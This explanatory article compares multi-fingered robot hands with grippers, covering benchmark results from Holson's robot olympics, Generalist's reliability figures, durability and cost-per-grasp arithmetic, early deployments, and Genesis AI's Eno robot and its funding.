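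Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months, robots from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for robots, had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The robots had simple grippers and no force sensors. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that they completed gold-medal tasks in three events and silver-medal tasks in the other two. They unlocked a door with a key, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Holson had thought keys and socks required many-fingered hands, but he admitted he was wrong, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

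Cameras near the fingers partly made up for the missing sense of touch. Holson told Scientific American that the robot can estimate force from images of its rubber fingertips deforming or a knife crushing the bread.

These robots' average success rate was only 52 percent, though. A medal requires only one uncut video, and the robot may take ten times as long as Holson did. Holson also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. The results show that a gripper can physically do these tasks, but not that a household could rely on one.

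The best evidence on reliability comes from Generalist, an American company whose robots also use grippers. *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for Generalist's previous model. The new model packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help, serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times and folded 86 T-shirts. Training seems to have accounted for most of the improvement, since Generalist describes no change to the grippers.

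Long streaks are more informative than a rounded percentage. After n successes in a row, a standard rule of thumb gives

failure rate < 3 / n, with 95 percent confidence

That means a failure rate below one in 600 for the 1,800 blocks, but for the 86 shirts the rate could be as high as one in 29. The rule assumes that Generalist didn't select its best run from many. Also, "without intervention" probably allows the robot to fumble and recover.

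Even a 99 percent success rate may not be enough for unattended work. A robot that packs a phone every 15.5 seconds and fails once in 100 attempts needs help about every 26 minutes. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs require a higher rate and that not every task it tried reached 99 percent.

Generalist's method also challenges Genesis's argument about data. Instead of making the robot's hand resemble a person's, as Genesis did, Generalist has people record demonstrations while holding a pair of robot grippers. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports that after one such demonstration, without further training, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten simple tasks, including opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet. Five minutes of data per task and a very short round of training raised the average to 83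 percent.

| System | Hand | Data for each task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis's demonstration platform, May 2026 | Five fingers | Under an hour for most difficult skills | 90–95% on many cooking steps, 50–60% on the two hardest |
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Gripper | Under 9 hours for most tasks | 52% on average |
| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | Gripper | About an hour | 99% on average |
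| Generalist's GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Gripper | 5 minutes | 83% on average |

The tasks differ too much to rank these systems. Packing blocks is repetitive, while Genesis's robot handled raw egg, a knife and a hot pan. Genesis hopes human-like hands will reduce the robot data needed for each new skill, but Generalist needs about as little with grippers. However, people holding grippers can only record tasks that grippers can do, so the case for Genesis's hand depends on tasks beyond a gripper's abilities.

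### Where extra fingers help

A useful test is peeling an orange without tools, a task that remained unclaimed after Holson's first round. Physical Intelligence called it impossible for its gripper, and its robot broke the rules by using a metal tool. Fingers should help, because some can hold the orange while others work under the peel. But people usually start with a thumbnail. Genesis hasn't mentioned fingernails, and a soft fingertip without a hard edge might slip no matter how many joints move it.

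Hanging a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out was another. The gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Genesis Hand 1.0 should fit if it really is the size of a human hand, but so would a slimmer gripper, which Physical Intelligence planned for its next version. Buttoning the shirt is a better argument for fingers, since one finger has to push the edge of the button through the hole while others hold the cloth.

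The unclaimed version of the key task is the clearest case for a 20-joint hand. Someone drops a bunch of keys into one of the robot's hands, and that hand has to find the right key, turn it around and insert it without help from the other. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the keys up from a table and reorient the key with both grippers, using the second arm in place of extra fingers. That works well unless the second arm is already holding something.

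Grippers can also use their surroundings. When one of Generalist's robots had a poor hold on a washer, it could set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slot to shift it, or use the other gripper. These methods all take extra time, and some need a free surface, but they don't require more motors.

Holson has since set a harder round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, with several tasks well suited to fingers. The robot has to find page 67 in a paperback it is holding, separate an egg yolk using the shell, and sort five playing cards while keeping them hidden from an opponent. In the card task, some fingers have to hold the fan of cards together while others pull one out and put it back elsewhere. A human-shaped hand has an obvious advantage here, though a robot with two grippers might manage.

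The need for 20 independent joints is less clear for hammering a nail. A hand has to hold the handle tightly through repeated impacts, which depends more on strong fingers and tough gears. Humanoid robots struggled with hammering at a competition in August 2026, even as they broke sprint records, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Moving boxes, folding shirts and loading parts into trays don't seem to need many joints either.

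Robot designers also have options between a two-jaw gripper and a copy of the human hand. Fabisch and colleagues cite simpler hands with three or four fingers, and a team at the Swiss university EPFL has built a hand whose identical fingers bend both ways, so it can grip objects on either side of the palm. Humans can't do that, so recordings of them contain no examples of it. A robot's wrist can also improve on the human one by turning without limit, which lets a gripper unscrew a lid in one continuous motion.

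More joints are useful only if the robot can control them. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot with a 22-joint hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other, and mostly used the gripper when operating the robot remotely. The hand was extremely hard to control, and its cables needed constant attention. Genesis's glove and model could largely solve the control problem, but they can't reduce the maintenance.

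### What a life rating in grasp cycles means

A life rating of 300,000 grasp cycles sounds generous. But a robot that grasps something every ten seconds reaches it in

300,000 × 10 s = 3,000,000 s, or about 35 days

of continuous work. In eight-hour shifts, five days a week, the same hand lasts about 104 shifts, or roughly five months. A rating of a million cycles, the maximum claimed for Flex 2, corresponds to about 116 days of continuous work.

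The rating also depends on the test. A hand that opens and closes in empty air wears much more slowly than one that squeezes a drill. For ball bearings, engineers use the formula

life ∝ (rated load / actual load)³

so doubling the load reduces the life to an eighth. Gear teeth, cables and soft coverings wear differently, but they also wear faster under heavier loads. A useful rating would therefore include the grip force and what counted as a failure. A torn fingertip covering might end a hand's useful life in a laboratory long before the gears wear out.

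The number of motors matters as well. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for Generalist's work, advertises an average of 100,000 hours between failures for its arm. This doesn't mean that one arm will run for 11 years. It means that a group of 100 arms running continuously should have a failure about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If each motorized joint in a hand were as reliable as that entire arm, and the joints failed independently, a hand with 20 of them would average

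100,000 hours / 20 = 5,000 hours

between joint failures, or about seven months of continuous work. A gripper with a single equally reliable motor would keep the full 100,000 hours. In the hand's favor, it may still be able to carry boxes with a dead joint in its little finger, whereas a gripper with a dead motor is useless.

Dividing price by life rating gives a minimum cost per grasp. No published life rating was found for Genesis Hand 1.0 or the Wuji hands, so this table combines the approximate prices of Wuji's hands ($16,000) and Unitree's Dex5-S ($6,000) with two possible lifetimes. The gripper figures are illustrative but typical of an industrial model.

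| Device | Price | Life in cycles | Cost per grasp | Cost per hour at 360 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fingered hand | $16,000 | 300,000 | 5.3 cents | $19 |
| Five-fingered hand | $16,000 | 1 million | 1.6 cents | $5.80 |
| Five-fingered hand | $6,000 | 300,000 | 2 cents | $7.20 |
| Five-fingered hand | $6,000 | 1 million | 0.6 cents | $2.20 |
| Industrial gripper | $5,000 | 10 million | 0.05 cents | $0.18 |

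A robot with two hands would wear out $38 worth of hardware per hour at the highest cost, more than a typical American warehouse worker earns, and under $5 at the lowest. Durability therefore affects the economics as much as the purchase price does. Replaceable fingers would also help, since the owner wouldn't have to discard the whole hand when one joint fails.

A hand can be worth the extra cost if it does work that would otherwise need a person, a second robot or special equipment. A laboratory that already owns ordinary pipettes and centrifuges might pay $5 an hour for hands that can use them, but a warehouse that only needs boxes moved probably wouldn't.

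### How many robot hands have regular jobs

Tyler Habowski of Kyber Labs was nearly right when he told Koetsier in the spring of 2026 that no robot hands were doing routine work, but there had been at least one substantial deployment. In 2025, Figure's humanoid robots, which have five-fingered hands, loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts over about 11 months. It retired that model in November, so the deployment doesn't contradict Habowski, but it shows that a factory had already used such hands for more than a demonstration. At one grasp per part, 90,000 parts is less than a third of a 300,000-cycle rating. Figure also identified the forearm, not the fingers, as the most common point of hardware failure.

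Robots running Physical Intelligence's model were working in businesses by February 2026. One handled laundry at a cleaner's and ran autonomously 92 percent of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a human controlled the laundry robot for the remaining 8 percent, it needed almost five minutes of help per hour. Physical Intelligence's own robots use grippers, but partner companies built these two and may have used different hands. Both jobs are much closer to routine use than anything Genesis had shown by then.

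No maker of a multi-fingered hand appears to have published a comparable record since Habowski spoke. For example, no figures are known for how well the hands of 1X's Neo have held up in households. Some factories may be using such hands without publicizing it, so the number in use could be higher than the public record suggests, though it is unlikely to be large.

### Eno and its first customers

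Genesis AI's own hands are entering use as part of the Eno robot. When the company launched Eno in June, it planned to start production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of the year. It planned to supply factories, logistics companies and laboratories first, then hotels and hospitals, and later homes.

Humanoid Guide, citing Forbes, gives a provisional payload of 3 to 5 kg per arm and a battery life of 4 to 6 hours. One arm could lift a drill or a full saucepan, but many warehouse boxes would need both arms. The fingers could reach their limit before the arms do. If Eno's fingertips press with 12 newtons, the figure Wuji states for its second hand, the earlier friction calculation implies that a thumb and one finger could hold only about 2 kg. Anything heavier would need more fingers or a grip around the object.

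Not all of the early markets make good use of the hands. A photo that Genesis supplied to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) shows Eno moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California, a job that two flat pads could do. Laboratories seem a much better match because they have many small containers, buttons and hand tools. Factories could fall anywhere between the two, depending on whether the robot loads parts or tapes cables.

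Genesis's most prominent partner is LG CNS, the technology services company of South Korea's LG group. In June 2026, the two announced plans to assess Eno in manufacturing and logistics, at LG's operations and among LG CNS's industrial customers in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026). The plans included a pilot to work out how the robots could fit into existing operations. *삼성이 투자하고 LG가 키운다…피지컬 AI 유망주에 동반 러브콜* (서, 2026) reports that by late November, LG CNS was moving to commercialize the robots at such sites.

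Genesis's latest funding round shows that investors expect the technology to work, but it isn't evidence that the hand is reliable. The company announced the $500 million round on 17 November 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) reports that Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse led the round, and that the venture arms of Nvidia, AMD and Samsung also invested. Together with the seed round, this brings Genesis's disclosed funding to $605 million. The new money will pay for better manipulation, more Eno robots, data collection and training.

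The customer trials still involve only a few robots, but Zhou expects to offer the product to a wider range of customers in 2027, according to Sina Finance's *Genesis AI的CEO：我不明白机器人为什么需要头* (2026).

No reliability data from these trials had appeared by early December 2026. Genesis hasn't published how often its robots need human help, how many hours they have worked or how often a hand needs repair. Gasgoo's *NVIDIA, AMD Invest; Genesis AI Raises 3.3 Billion Yuan* (2026) notes that the success rates and consistency of Genesis's robots at customer sites still need verification. Genesis AI's product page nonetheless describes Eno as operating "reliably across factories, laboratories, hospitals, and homes". The page offers a waitlist but lists no price.

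Genesis could get a first durability figure from a single robot. Working eight-hour shifts at one grasp every ten seconds, the robot would put almost 3,000 cycles a day on a hand. A hand that started such a trial in November 2026 would reach 300,000 cycles by spring 2027, if it lasted that long.
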